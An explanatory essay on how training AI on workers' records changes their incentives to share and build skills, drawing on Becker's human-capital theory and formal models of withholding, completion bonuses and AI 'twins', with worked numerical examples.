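# How capturing workers' judgement in AI changes incentives to build and share skills

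## The economics of skill and what AI capture adds

Customer-support centres have long recorded their agents' calls and chats, mainly to check quality. Some companies now train AI systems on those records so that weaker agents can draw on the methods of the best ones. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes one such assistant at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. It uses a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The assistant suggests replies during each customer chat, and the agent is free to ignore them.

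*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports that AI suppliers often ask a client for recordings of its top performers, and that in many cases the transcripts are labelled as the work of a recognised top agent. With enough labelled examples, a model can learn what those agents do differently, including habits that nobody at the company has written down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that top workers are generally not paid for supplying the examples.

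Capture means turning a worker's know-how into data, documents or a model that the employer can use without that worker. It raises two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether a worker who knows that her chats feed a model shares less of what she knows. The second is whether a newcomer who expects the same treatment puts less effort into becoming skilled.

AI capture can affect experts' willingness to share skills and newcomers' incentive to learn them differently, because experts have already put in the effort to build their skills and newcomers have not. Where experts can easily hide what they know, they may share less, but the skill keeps its value to them and newcomers still have a reason to acquire it. Where experts cannot hide what they know, sharing will look perfect, but any damage will be to learning and may take years to show.

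### Who pays for skill

Economists use the term human capital for skill and knowledge that take time or money to acquire and raise what a person can produce. The American economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of who pays for it in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), which divides skill by where it is useful. General skill is worth as much to other employers as to the present one. A machinist who learned the trade in the army, for example, can use it at a steel or aircraft firm. Firm-specific skill is worth more to the present employer than to any other. Becker's examples include knowing one's way around a particular organisation and flying a fighter plane.

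If a firm teaches a worker a general skill in a competitive labour market, rivals will then offer her up to her full new value, so the firm must raise her pay by the whole gain or lose her. Because the firm earns no return on the training, it will not pay for it. The worker pays instead, by accepting a low wage while she learns.

Learning a purely firm-specific skill does not raise the wage a worker could get from rival firms. If her employer pays for all the training and keeps all the return, it loses its investment when she quits, and if she pays for all of it, she loses hers when the firm lays her off. Becker concluded that the two sides share the cost and the return, and that the firm pays a trained worker somewhat more than she could earn elsewhere, to keep her.

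The formula W = MP − (1 − a)C covers both cases. W is the wage during training, MP is what the trainee could have produced in that time without training, C is the full cost of the training (including lost output), and a is the fraction of the return that the firm collects. Suppose a trainee could produce $40,000 and her training costs $12,000. If the skill is general, a is zero and her wage is $28,000. If it is firm-specific and the firm collects half the return, her wage is $34,000. Each side pays in proportion to the return it expects, so a change in who gets the return should also change who is willing to invest.

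Employers do pay for general training, which Becker's competitive case rules out. Loewenstein and Spletzer, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that employers often covered the fees for outside seminars, business-school courses and apprenticeships. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this by dropping the assumption of perfect competition, and they surveyed the resulting theories in *Beyond Becker* (1999). *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* formalises the central idea, wage compression. Frictions in the labour market can hold wages down so that pay rises more slowly with skill than output does. Training that adds $10,000 a year to a worker's output might add only $6,000 to her wage, and the firm keeps $4,000 for every year she stays. The firm therefore has a reason to pay for the training even though the skill is general, as it would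 for a skill specific to the firm.

One source of such friction is information. In *Why Do Firms Train?* the same two economists start from the fact that an employer knows its own worker's ability better than a rival does. A rival that cannot tell a strong worker from a weak one will not offer the strong one her full value, which gives her current employer some power over her wage and a reason to train her. Their model has two possible equilibria, one with many quits and little training and the other with few quits and much training.

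Employers often invest in workers' general skills, and their return depends on how long the trained worker stays. A firm that has used AI to capture a worker's judgement keeps part of that return after she leaves. This might make the firm more willing to train people, or it might reduce the number of trained people it needs.

### Hold-up

Firm-specific skill also makes it hard to determine what a worker should be paid. Becker took an example from the economist Alfred Marshall, a head clerk whose knowledge of a business's people and affairs is of no use to any other business. If the clerk left, the firm might lose several times his salary, while he could probably not earn half that salary elsewhere. His pay can fall anywhere between those amounts, and Marshall thought the exact point was arbitrary in theory. Becker replied that Marshall had overlooked turnover, since a firm that underpays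 its clerk risks losing him.

Hold-up is underinvestment by a party that expects another to bargain for part of the return once the cost is sunk. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) analyses a firm that invests and then bargains with a union. If the two cannot sign a binding contract, any union power lowers investment. The firm acts as though capital cost more than its purchase price, and the mark-up grows with the union's power. Profits are lower than under binding contracts, and a union above a certain level of power also does worse, so both sides can lose from the lack of a binding contract.

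For skill, the roles are reversed, because the worker invests and the employer bargains over the return. For example, a support agent might be able to master the quirks of her company's product, which would add $12,000 to what she produces there and nothing to what she could produce elsewhere. She and the company bargain over the $12,000 after she has already paid the cost of learning. If they split it evenly, she gets $6,000, so she will learn the skill if it costs her $5,000 but not if it costs $8,000, even though it produces more than it costs in both cases.

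Each side's share depends on its outside option, meaning what it is left with if bargaining fails. General skill protects the worker because other employers will pay for it. Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002), in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, argue that the chance to provide specific training gives an employer a reason to pay for general training too, and that the general training in turn reduces the hold-up problem.

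### Why skill used to be hard to take

Hold-up is a dispute over how to divide the return on a skill. Until recently, the worker had one large advantage in that dispute, because nobody could use the skill without her. Becker made this point in response to an old worry that firms will not train people because rivals will poach them, just as they will not fund inventions that rivals can copy. He thought the comparison was misleading because anyone can use an invention that isn't protected by patents or secrecy, whereas "a skill cannot be used without permission of the person possessing it." He thought the incentive to invest in training came from this automatic property right.

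Appropriability is the share of the return on a skill or idea that the person or firm who invested in it can keep. Firms can raise their share through legal means such as trade secret law and noncompete agreements, which bar a worker from joining or starting a rival for a set time. Workers have mostly relied on being able to take their skills with them when they leave.

That fact was especially secure for tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not written down and may be unable to state. The term comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist may ride well with no idea, or a wrong theory, of how she keeps her balance. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but still need practice under a teacher to recognise it at the bedside. Polanyi allowed that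 a patient observer could identify some of the movements in a skill, but he thought motion studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover the knack of combining them.

The motion-study programme of the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor is the obvious precedent for capture by AI. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) called traditional knowledge "the principal asset or possession of every tradesman" and wanted managers to gather it, classify it and reduce it to rules that would replace the workman's own judgment. They were to find ten or fifteen men especially skilful at a job, preferably in different establishments, and time each man's motions with a stopwatch. They would then discard the slow and useless motions and combine the quickest into a single series, which became the standard for everyone. Taylor also saw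 that a workman who found a better method would almost inevitably keep it secret, so as to outproduce the others and earn more. His remedy was to have management discover the methods and pay men 30 to 100 per cent above their ordinary wages for completing the set task on time. That bonus rewarded following the method, and the men whose motions made up the method had no particular claim on the result.

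Conventional software had the same limit as the stopwatch. A programmer has to spell out each step, so tasks whose steps nobody can state are hard to automate. The economist David Autor argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that this explains much of the history of computerization. Machine learning works from examples instead, so a language model trained on many polite refusals can write one without a programmer defining politeness. It can therefore capture skill that experts can't explain, at least where that skill leaves a trace in the record. A chat transcript, for example, includes everything the customer read but not what the agent noticed and decided to leave alone.

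### From hired expertise to an owned asset

Cullen and colleagues describe AI capture as a change in who owns expertise. As long as expertise stayed with workers and was hard to transfer, a firm had to "rent" it by continuing to employ them. With detailed records of how they work, the firm can turn part of that expertise into AI capital, which it owns and can use in many places at once. In their formal model, this improves the firm's outside option because the firm can still produce something when a post is vacant.

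Suppose the assistant trained on the support agent's chats lets the company obtain $5,000 of the $12,000 without her. Only the other $7,000 now depends on an agreement between them, and an even split gives her $3,500 instead of $6,000. Learning the skill costs her $5,000, so it is no longer worthwhile for her. Becker's reply to Marshall is also somewhat weaker, because a firm that loses less when its clerk leaves has less reason to pay him extra to stay.

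The company could prevent this by making a binding promise, before she learns, to pay her for what the model captures. Tacit knowledge used to protect workers from capture, but now it makes such a promise hard to write. If the company cannot observe what she knows, it cannot easily specify what she must contribute or check that she has contributed it.

When a single employer captures workers' skills in AI, firm-specific skill is more at risk of losing value than general skill, because only that employer pays for it, and the employer now has a partial substitute. Workers with general skill can still sell it elsewhere, and one company's private model doesn't change what other employers offer. Those offers fall if the same capability spreads through the market, for instance because a supplier sells it to everybody. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson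 (2026) write that expertise commands high pay only if some valuable activity requires it and it is scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people safe, but the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost anyone can learn the guard's job in one to three days.

Capture does not always destroy scarcity, and Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the design of the tool matters. They imagine two AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One directs uncertified people step by step, so airlines no longer need to pay for a trained mechanic. The other learns from a vast set of cases handled by experienced technicians, but it requires a trained user, whom it helps with harder repairs. The second tool could make training more valuable even though it relies on captured experience, although senior technicians might face new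 competition from juniors. The argument that capture weakens the reason to learn therefore has to assume that the resulting system replaces the skill more than it adds to what a skilled person can do.

### The forms capture takes

Forms of capture differ in the skill they reach and in how much a reluctant worker can keep back.

| Form | Skill it reaches | What a reluctant worker can do |
|---|---|---|
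| Recordings of calls and chats | Tacit as well as stated; general (calming an angry customer) and firm-specific (known product faults) | Little, short of doing the job worse or talking on another channel |
| Written procedures and agent "skill" files | Only what someone can put into words; often firm-specific | Leave out the useful parts |
| Screen and event logs | Routine computer work, often firm-specific; the steps more than the reasons for them | Work outside the monitored system |
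| Expert labelling and correction | Tacit judgment, general or firm-specific | Decline, or take less care |
| Video of physical work | Manual skill, often general | Little while the camera is on |

Written procedures are the oldest of these, and AI has changed who writes and reads them. An agent skill file is a set of instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that an AI agent loads when it meets a certain kind of task. An expert may write it, but a model can also draft this sort of document from recordings. *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to extract question-and-answer pairs from a contact centre's past conversations and store them as a knowledge base for an automated agent. The company gets a manual without asking anyone to write one. The manual keeps the content of the answers but loses much of the manner in which good human agents gave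 them.

Screen logs are used in robotic process automation, where software records an employee clicking through applications, copying data between forms or generating reports, and builds a bot that repeats the routine. Video can capture manual skills too. Cullen and colleagues cite a surgical robot that learned suturing from recordings of keyhole operations. They also mention NYUTron, a medical language model that NYU Langone's hospitals trained on ten years of notes by their own doctors and nurses. Clinicians wrote those notes to care for patients, long before anyone thought of them as training data, so they had no reason to hold anything back.

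Expert labelling is the form of capture that targets judgment directly. The columnist Sarah O'Connor, in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), describes how the investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out the news stories and financial documents that matter for its decisions. Better-written instructions did not help, because they convey only what an expert can put into words. The firm instead had its experts help fine-tune a smaller model, which means training it further on examples of the task. O'Connor concludes that bespoke systems need employees' consent and active collaboration, and that an employer can no longer simply send people with stopwatches onto the floor. This is true of labelling, because an expert who gives careless answers spoils the product. It is much less true of recorded calls, which an employer can collect without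 the agent's help. The agent will not work any differently if she does not know what the recordings are for.

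## Models of why workers hold back what they know

In the simplest case of the formal model by Cullen and colleagues, workers do not know that their records train an AI model. They reveal everything, and their pay falls at the next negotiation. Most of the formal model deals with workers who anticipate the pay cut.

### A two-period model of withholding

One firm and several workers interact over two periods. In each period, the firm first bargains with each worker over her wage. She then chooses how much of her know-how to put into the job, and her output equals the amount she contributes. Her skill, θ, is the most she can contribute. Contributing less takes effort, because she has to keep a method off the record. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI system on what the workers contributed. The system's quality, α, is what a job would produce without its skilled worker, whether the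 AI works alone or helps a low-skilled person.

The results depend on two limits on contracts. The firm cannot tie a wage to know-how it has not yet observed, and neither side can commit in the first period to a job or a wage in the second.

The second-period wage is then w₂ = γ(θ − α). As in the support agent's case, the worker and the firm divide only what the firm cannot get without her, and γ, her bargaining share, is the fraction she receives. Without AI, they divide all of θ, so she earns γθ. If α exceeds θ, her wage falls to zero.

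Workers hide nothing in the second period because no negotiation follows it. In the first period, each worker compares the cost of hiding knowledge with the later wage that hiding protects. The second period can also carry more weight than the first, which suits cases where a worker has much to lose from being copied.

This model is from the September 2025 draft. A March 2026 version has a new survey sample, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, gives the same argument that withholding knowledge makes sense for each worker but leaves workers worse off as a group.

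### An example with three workers

As an illustration, three workers can each produce 100 per period, and each has a bargaining share of one half. In the first of two periods, each can reveal all 100 or only 50, and hiding the rest costs her 5. AI quality is 0.6 times the largest amount any of them reveals, as it might be for a system that copies the best worker it observes. The two periods count equally.

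Without AI, each worker earns 50 per period and the firm keeps 50, so each side gets 100 over the two periods.

If all three workers reveal everything, first-period pay is still 50. No worker can get more in return for her data, because the AI would learn just as much from the other two. AI quality reaches 60, so each second-period agreement adds only 40 and the wage drops to 20. Each worker earns 70 in total and the firm earns 130 per worker. Output does not change, because the firm never replaces a worker who can produce 100 with an AI that produces 60. The firm uses the AI only as a threat in bargaining, which moves 30 from each worker to the firm.

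If all three hide, each produces only 50 in the first period. Subtracting the hiding cost of 5 leaves 45 to split, so the worker and the firm each net 22.5 (the worker is paid 27.5 and bears the hiding cost). AI quality is 30, so the second-period wage is half of 70, or 35. Over both periods, the worker gets 57.5 and the firm gets 87.5.

| | AI quality | Worker's total | Firm's total per worker |
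|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 100 | 100 |
| All reveal | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| All hide | 30 | 57.5 | 87.5 |

Both outcomes with AI are equilibria, meaning that no worker can do better by changing only her own behaviour. If the other two workers reveal everything, the AI will reach 60 whatever the third does, so hiding would cost her 5 and protect nothing. If the other two hide, hiding gives her a later wage of 35, or 30 after the cost of hiding, while revealing would give her 20 because the AI would learn everything from her alone. Her first-period wage does not affect this choice because she and the firm have already agreed on it.

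Hiding knowledge lowers output, which hurts both the firm and the worker. Compared with having no AI, the firm saves 15 on each second-period wage but loses 27.5 of first-period profit. The worker loses 27.5 in the first period and another 15 in the second.

The workers would also do better if they all revealed what they know, getting 70 each instead of 57.5, but they may not do so. Once first-period wages are fixed, each of the three workers ends up 10 better off if they all hide their knowledge than if they all reveal it. A firm that expects hiding therefore offers only 27.5 at the start. Cullen and colleagues conclude that both sides can gain if the firm commits not to train on its workers' data. In the example, that commitment would raise the firm's total from 87.5 to 100 per worker.

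### When hiding pays

Whether there are two equilibria depends on how the workers' contributions combine. Cullen and colleagues assume that contributions are substitutes, so the more the AI has learned from other people, the less it gains from one more. A worker therefore gains little by hiding what she knows if her colleagues have already taught the AI most of the job. If AI quality were instead 0.3 times the sum of what all three workers reveal, each worker who hid would lower AI quality by 15 and raise her own later wage by 7.5, whatever the others did. This is more than the 5 that hiding costs, so everybody would hide and there would be no second equilibrium.

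In the original example, hiding protects at most 15 of later pay, so everyone would reveal what they know if hiding cost more than that. Hiding probably costs a support agent on a recorded line more than it protects, and AI tools may put other workers in the same position. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that where AI-assisted work is the norm, people must trade off withholding their expertise against using tools that help with today's job. For example, a correction that an analyst types to get a usable answer can also go into a log that improves a shared system.

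At the other extreme, suppose workers can hide everything they know without losing anything by it, and the AI can never outperform any of them. Cullen and colleagues prove that nobody contributes anything in the first period, the AI learns nothing, and the firm and every worker are strictly worse off than without AI. This is a limiting case, since a worker who contributed nothing would normally lose her job.

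A worker has more bargaining power if nobody else can take her place. Suppose that the AI can learn from only one of the three workers, and that she cannot hide what she knows. The firm knows when it hires her that her records will cut its second-period wages by 30 per worker. Under the model's bargaining rule, she gets half of the joint gain from hiring her, or 110 in the first period and 20 in the second. Her total of 130 is more than she would earn without AI, while her two colleagues get 70 each.

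Cullen and colleagues raise this possibility, but it depends on how much hiding her knowledge costs the worker. If she could hide it for 5, she would gain 10 by doing so after agreeing her wage, so the firm would not pay her 110. The possibility also fits poorly with call centres, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that top agents generally get nothing for the examples they supply. Perhaps those agents do not know what their records are worth, or several of them could each have taught the system, so none could demand payment.

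### Paying a worker to train her replacement

Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about pay. In their model, a worker employed to train her firm's AI earns more than she would without the AI and is better off overall.

These models build on Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's 1984 theory of why firms pay more than they seem to need to. An employer cannot watch everybody all the time. If a job were only just worth having, a worker would lose nothing by being dismissed and might as well slack off. The firm therefore pays a rent, meaning pay above the least she would accept, and the prospect of losing it keeps her working.

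Gans and Landry add an AI system that learns the job from the worker's effort. The worker has three choices. She can shirk, which produces nothing and teaches the system nothing. She can cooperate, so the system learns as she works. Or she can obstruct, doing the job properly while keeping the system from learning, for example by leaving exceptions unlabelled or dealing with customers on unrecorded channels.

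The job ends once training succeeds, so a worker who cooperates hastens the loss of her own job, while one who shirks does not. Dismissal is a weaker threat to someone who will lose the job anyway, so the firm has to make the job more valuable to her while it lasts.

In a made-up example, effort costs a worker the equivalent of $30,000 a year, and the firm takes three months on average to catch a shirker, a rate of four times a year. Without AI, the job must be worth $7,500 more to her than unemployment to deter shirking, because her expected loss from dismissal (4 × $7,500 a year) then equals the $30,000 a year she would save by shirking.

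Now suppose that an AI system would take a year on average to learn the job from her. If she cooperates, she loses the job at a rate of once a year, so shirking raises that rate by only three a year instead of four. The job must therefore be worth $30,000 ÷ 3, or $10,000. In symbols, the rent rises from c/λ to c/(λ − μ), where c is the yearly cost of effort, λ is the rate at which the firm catches shirkers and μ is the rate at which training finishes. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, her wage has to rise from $30,750 to $41,000 a year, which is much more than the increase in the rent because she has less time to collect that rent.

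When a system learns slowly, the firm can create a job that would not otherwise exist and pay the worker more than she produces, because she is also building an asset for the firm. If the system would learn quickly, the firm can be unwilling to pay the higher wage that training requires and so hire no one. The system is then never trained, and the job disappears without being automated.

A firm that can choose its training speed may also go slower than the technology allows, partly because the worker's rent rises steeply with speed. In the illustration, training that took four months on average would raise the rent from $10,000 to $30,000. Gans and Landry show that, beyond some speed, going faster raises the worker's rent by more than it raises the total gain.

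The other reason is obstruction. A worker who obstructs the training does the same work for the same pay as one who cooperates, so she chooses whichever lets her keep the job longer. If the firm would take six months on average to notice obstruction and training would take only four, she obstructs. To get her to cooperate, the firm has to slow the training to six months or more. Nobody obstructs at that pace, so a researcher would find no sabotage in the firm even though the threat of it had set the pace of automation.

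### The completion bonus

Both effects go away if the firm pays the worker a bonus when the system is finished equal to the rent she would earn without AI, which is $7,500 in the illustration. Finishing the system then takes away a job worth $7,500 and gives her $7,500 in cash, so she has no reason to delay it. Her rent falls back to $7,500, so she loses the $2,500 she would have gained from the AI. Her wage goes back to $30,750, and the firm can train as fast as the technology permits. A smaller bonus would still let the firm train faster than it could with wages alone.

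A worker may doubt that the firm will pay a promised bonus for completing the AI's training, because once the system works, the firm saves money by denying that her cooperation completed it. Gans and Landry predict such bonuses only where someone can verify that training has finished and the firm can credibly promise a large enough sum. Completion would be easier to verify for a narrow task, such as sorting invoices, than for a support assistant that the company retrains every few months and never declares finished.

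### Pay while the system learns and afterwards

The two papers reach different conclusions about pay largely because they model wages set at different times. In Cullen and colleagues' model, AI affects the wage that firm and worker bargain over after the system has learned. In Gans and Landry's, the firm sets pay when it hires the worker, before the system has learned. They point out that a single deployment could produce both effects, with wages rising during training and then falling for the workers who remain. A study that compared pay only before and during training could therefore record a gain and miss the later loss.

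The order of events also varies between models. In *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025), a worker decides how much to invest in training an AI "twin" that imitates her style, and the firm offers a contract afterwards. The twin could help her produce better work or, over time, replace her.

The papers also differ on whether hiding lowers output. Cullen and colleagues assume it does, because output equals the knowledge a worker contributes, whereas an obstructor in the other model produces as much as anyone. This matters a good deal in the three-worker example. Suppose a worker who hides still produces 100 in the first period but keeps half of her know-how out of the records. If all three do this, there is 95 to split in the first period, and the totals become 82.5 for each worker and 112.5 for the firm. The workers now do better by hiding than by revealing, and the firm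 still does better than it would without AI. The only waste is the 5 each worker spends on hiding.

Whether withholding knowledge leaves everyone worse off depends on how workers do it. Gans and Landry note that the methods workers choose most often in the survey by Cullen and colleagues, talking off the record and writing less detailed documentation, need not reduce output. That is probably right for the worker's own output in the short run, but colleagues who need the missing detail may still be worse off.

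### Slow teachers and hidden improvements

Experts had reasons to ration what they teach long before AI. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) models an expert who trains a novice in a general skill. The novice has no money, so he can pay for his training only with his work, and he can leave at any time with what he has learned. He stays because he has more to learn. Faster teaching makes him more productive but leaves him less reason to stay. The expert therefore profits most from a long apprenticeship. The novice gets enough free training at the start to produce 1/e (about 37 per cent) of full output, then works in exchange for the rest of his training.

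A novice who can produce x a year gives up x by working a year unpaid, so the year's teaching must add at least that much to the value of his future output. His knowledge must therefore grow at the rate of interest, r, so an apprenticeship of T years has to start at e^(−rT) of full output. The expert's takings, discounted to the start, are then T × e^(−rT) times a year's full output. They are largest when T = 1/r, which gives the starting fraction of 1/e. With interest at 10 per cent the apprenticeship lasts ten years, and at 5 per cent twenty, even if the novice could have learned everything in one.

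Unlike an apprentice, an AI system cannot leave, and the firm owns whatever it produces, so the expert who trains it cannot collect payment from it directly. She gains from teaching slowly only because she keeps her job for longer. The completion bonus compensates her for handing over the last of what she knows, as unpaid labour compensates an expert who trains an apprentice.

The workman in Taylor's account who kept a better method secret also had a sound reason. *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (Carmichael and Macleod, 2000) notes that workers paid by the piece should welcome techniques that raise output, but firms always seem to cut the rate once workers earn too much. The workers respond by restricting output and keeping good ideas to themselves. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Workers have the same reason to withhold what they know from AI, because the firm can use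 what they reveal now to worsen their terms later. Unlike a cut in the piece rate, though, a trained model may also reduce the number of workers the firm needs.

Carmichael and Macleod show that secrecy among workers is inevitable in a competitive environment, but that some firms in noncompetitive environments can use piece rates to get workers to cooperate. They find support for this in the nineteenth-century English cotton-spinning industry and at Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer.

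### How far the assumptions hold

Both models of AI training assume that a worker gets nothing if she leaves. This is a strong assumption for anyone with a general skill. In the three-worker example, suppose another employer would pay the same worker 45 in the second period. Hiding then protects 12.5 of her later pay, compared with 15 when she has nowhere to go. If the other employer would pay 70, hiding protects nothing, because she can get 70 whether the AI's quality is 30 or 60. She would reveal everything and avoid the cost of hiding.

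Experiments on the ratchet effect support this. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found that people held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated this behaviour, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

That seems hard to reconcile with the finding that competition makes secrecy inevitable. The difference may lie partly in what the workers are hiding. Macleod and Kenemoto, in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers*, show that competition for older workers makes efficient piece rates possible when workers would otherwise hide their ability. They contrast this with Robert Gibbons's result that piece rates are always inefficient when the firm cannot observe how difficult the job is. A rival will bid for an able worker, but it has no use for knowing that a job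 at another company is easier than it looks.

If this reading is right, withholding should be most common for firm-specific know-how. Cullen and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI models typically lack an organisation's specialised knowledge, so this is also the knowledge that a company most needs from its own staff.

The assumption that firms cannot measure contributions fits tacit know-how in open-ended work better than expert labelling, where a firm can compare several experts' answers to the same question. In the example, when all three workers hide what they know, one who switched to revealing everything would lose 10, while the firm would gain 50 in extra output and 45 in savings on three later wages, or 95 in total. If the firm could observe what she revealed, the two could easily agree on a price. Her colleagues would lose 15 each, which is also why individual ownership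 of work data may fail to protect workers as a group.

A bonus for the finished system requires less measurement, because the firm only has to check how well the AI performs. Suppose the firm promised each of the three workers 11 if AI quality reached 60. Revealing would then be each worker's best choice whatever the others did, so the equilibrium in which everyone hides would disappear. But the firm would owe the bonus after it already had the finished system, and the two-period model rules out that kind of promise.

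Reputation might make a firm's promise not to train on its workers' records believable. A firm that expects to hire many more people has a reason to treat its current workers fairly, which a two-period model leaves out. In the example, breaking the promise would gain the firm 30 per worker once. If every later group of workers hid what they knew as a result, the firm would lose 12.5 per worker each time. Ignoring interest, three later groups would be enough to make breaking the promise unprofitable.

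If a job stays the same, an AI system trained to do it remains useful, so later workers will bargain with a firm that already has the system and no longer needs their goodwill. Reputation should therefore restrain firms most where products and customers change so fast that a trained model is soon out of date.

Workers care about more than pay. Those in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) also considered how much say they would keep over later uses of their expertise, so some might hold back what they know even if their wages were safe.

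These models of AI training take skill as given. In Cullen and colleagues' model, θ is a fixed number, and Gans and Landry assume that a firm can immediately replace a dismissed worker with an identical one. But newcomers still have to learn the job, and their later wage is the return on learning it. In the example, AI cuts that wage from 50 to 20 if everyone reveals what they know and to 35 if everyone hides it. In *The AI Skill Trap*, Cai (2026) instead lets workers build skill on the job while AI learns from their past work.

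## Models of how capture changes the choice to build skill

A newcomer who expects capture can protect herself more simply by not learning a skill than by hiding what she knows. Suppose learning a skill would cost a worker 30 and add 100 to what she produces over her time in the job, for a net gain of 70.

If the skill is firm-specific and she splits the gain equally with her employer, she earns 50, so she learns. If the employer can first copy 60 per cent of the skill, they split only the remaining 40, as in the support agent's case. Her half is 20, so she doesn't learn. The employer also loses, because without her skill it earns nothing, whereas it would have earned 50 if copying had been impossible.

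If the skill is general and rivals lack the copy, they still bid 100 for the worker, so she learns the skill. Her employer will not match that bid, because she adds only 40 to what its copy already produces. She leaves and the copy stays, so capture increases turnover without reducing learning. A rival might bid more than 100, since hiring her would let it make its own copy.

Suppose a worker can learn a skill that costs her 30 and is worth 100 to any employer, and an AI copy captures 60 per cent of it. If a supplier sells the copy to every employer, rival employers bid only 40 for her skill. She still learns it, but she gains 10 instead of 70. If the copy captured more than 70 per cent of the skill, she would not learn it.

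| Who values the skill | Who has the copy | What she earns from the skill | Does she learn at a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer only | Nobody | 50 | Yes |
| Her employer only | Her employer | 20 | No |
| All employers | Her employer | 100 | Yes |
| All employers | All employers | 40 | Yes, but with little to spare |

The effect on learning therefore depends on how widely the copy is available as well as how widely the skill can be used. A copy that starts out private may also reach other firms. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that gathers data from its own workers, can buy more from outside, and sells its data when it closes.

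### What a copy that everyone has does to the price of skill

Public chatbots are the closest thing to a copy of workers' judgement that every employer has. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested how the arrival of chatbots changed the rewards for skill on Upwork, an online market for freelance work. Their data cover 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used each freelancer's posted hourly rate and profile (education, past jobs, skill tags, client feedback and so on) to predict how much work that person got, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction.

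After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the contribution of the skill information fell by about 7.8 per cent in the job categories most exposed to AI, relative to a category with no exposure. The contribution of price rose by about 1.1 per cent. Freelancers with strong profiles also lost more of their advantage in the exposed categories, and work moved towards freelancers who charged less. The effects were largest at the end of the period, so they may still have been growing.

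This supports the idea that a widely available copy lowers the market return on general skill. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because a 7.8 per cent fall in predictive weight is not a 7.8 per cent fall in pay. The profiles come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so they leave out anyone who had closed an account by then, perhaps including some of the people AI hurt most. Siddiq and Zhang measured what clients reward, not whether freelancers responded by learning less.

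### Training one's own twin

In Wu and Sundararajan's model, the worker already has her skill and invests in training her AI twin. Training costs nothing, never makes results worse and never makes the work harder. The efficient choice is therefore always to train the twin as fully as possible, but the worker often trains it less.

Her manager sees whether a job turned out well but not how hard she worked. Let p₀ be the chance of a good result from the twin alone, p₁ the chance if she also works hard, and c the cost of her effort in money terms. To get her to work hard, the manager has to pay her c/(p₁ − p₀) for each good result. After subtracting c, she keeps an average rent of c × p₀/(p₁ − p₀). This rent grows when the twin gets better on its own, because a good result is then weaker evidence that she worked hard, so the manager must pay more to get her to do so. The rent shrinks when the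 twin makes her work easier, which lowers c.

In a made-up case, a good result is worth $2,000 more than a bad one and effort costs her $100 per job.

| | Twin alone succeeds | Worker and twin succeed | Worker's rent | Manager's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 80% | $100 | $1,400 |
| Training that mostly helps the pair | 45% | 95% | $90 | $1,710 |
| Training that mostly helps the twin alone | 55% | 85% | $183 | $1,417 |

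She refuses training that mostly helps the pair because she would lose $10, even though it would add $300 to the combined total. She accepts training that mostly helps the twin alone, which adds only $100. If that second kind of training also halved the cost of her effort, her rent would drop to $92 and she would refuse it too. A small payment in return for training would solve the problem, but in the model she trains the twin before the manager offers a contract.

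She also has to avoid training the twin so well that the manager drops her. If a good result were worth only $800 more than a bad one, the twin that succeeds 55 per cent of the time would be worth $440 per job on its own, against $397 if the manager also employed her. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that experts are most likely to be replaced where quality matters little, as with a picture for a blog post, and that experts in high-stakes work can train their twins with less risk of being replaced.

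This assumes that the worker looks ahead. A worker who thinks only about her current job trains the twin as far as she can, because it makes her work easier or better, and she may lose her job in the next period. This risk is greatest where training brings the largest immediate gains.

The model also covers a twin that gets worse without fresh human input, for instance because the products change. The manager may then rehire the worker for one period to retrain the twin, run it alone for several periods, and repeat. A newcomer who acquired the expertise would earn a wage from it only in the retraining periods, so learning it is worthwhile only if the learning cost is small.

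### Firms that invest in workers who can leave

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much skill a worker builds. The AI does the task better than she does when it works, but sometimes it fails and she has to do the task unaided. The firm chooses her "engagement", meaning how much of the work goes through her. More engagement builds her skill but lowers output today, while too little lets her skill erode. Wages follow a market schedule, so a firm cannot attract people by paying more than its rivals.

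A worker's skill holds steady when engagement, the share of work that goes through her, equals γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the chance that the AI fails, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of erosion. The paper's numerical illustrations set φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3. With those values, if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, 57 per cent of the work has to go through her, and if it fails 10 per cent of the time, 86 per cent does. A more reliable AI therefore makes human skill more expensive to maintain, even though the firm needs it less often.

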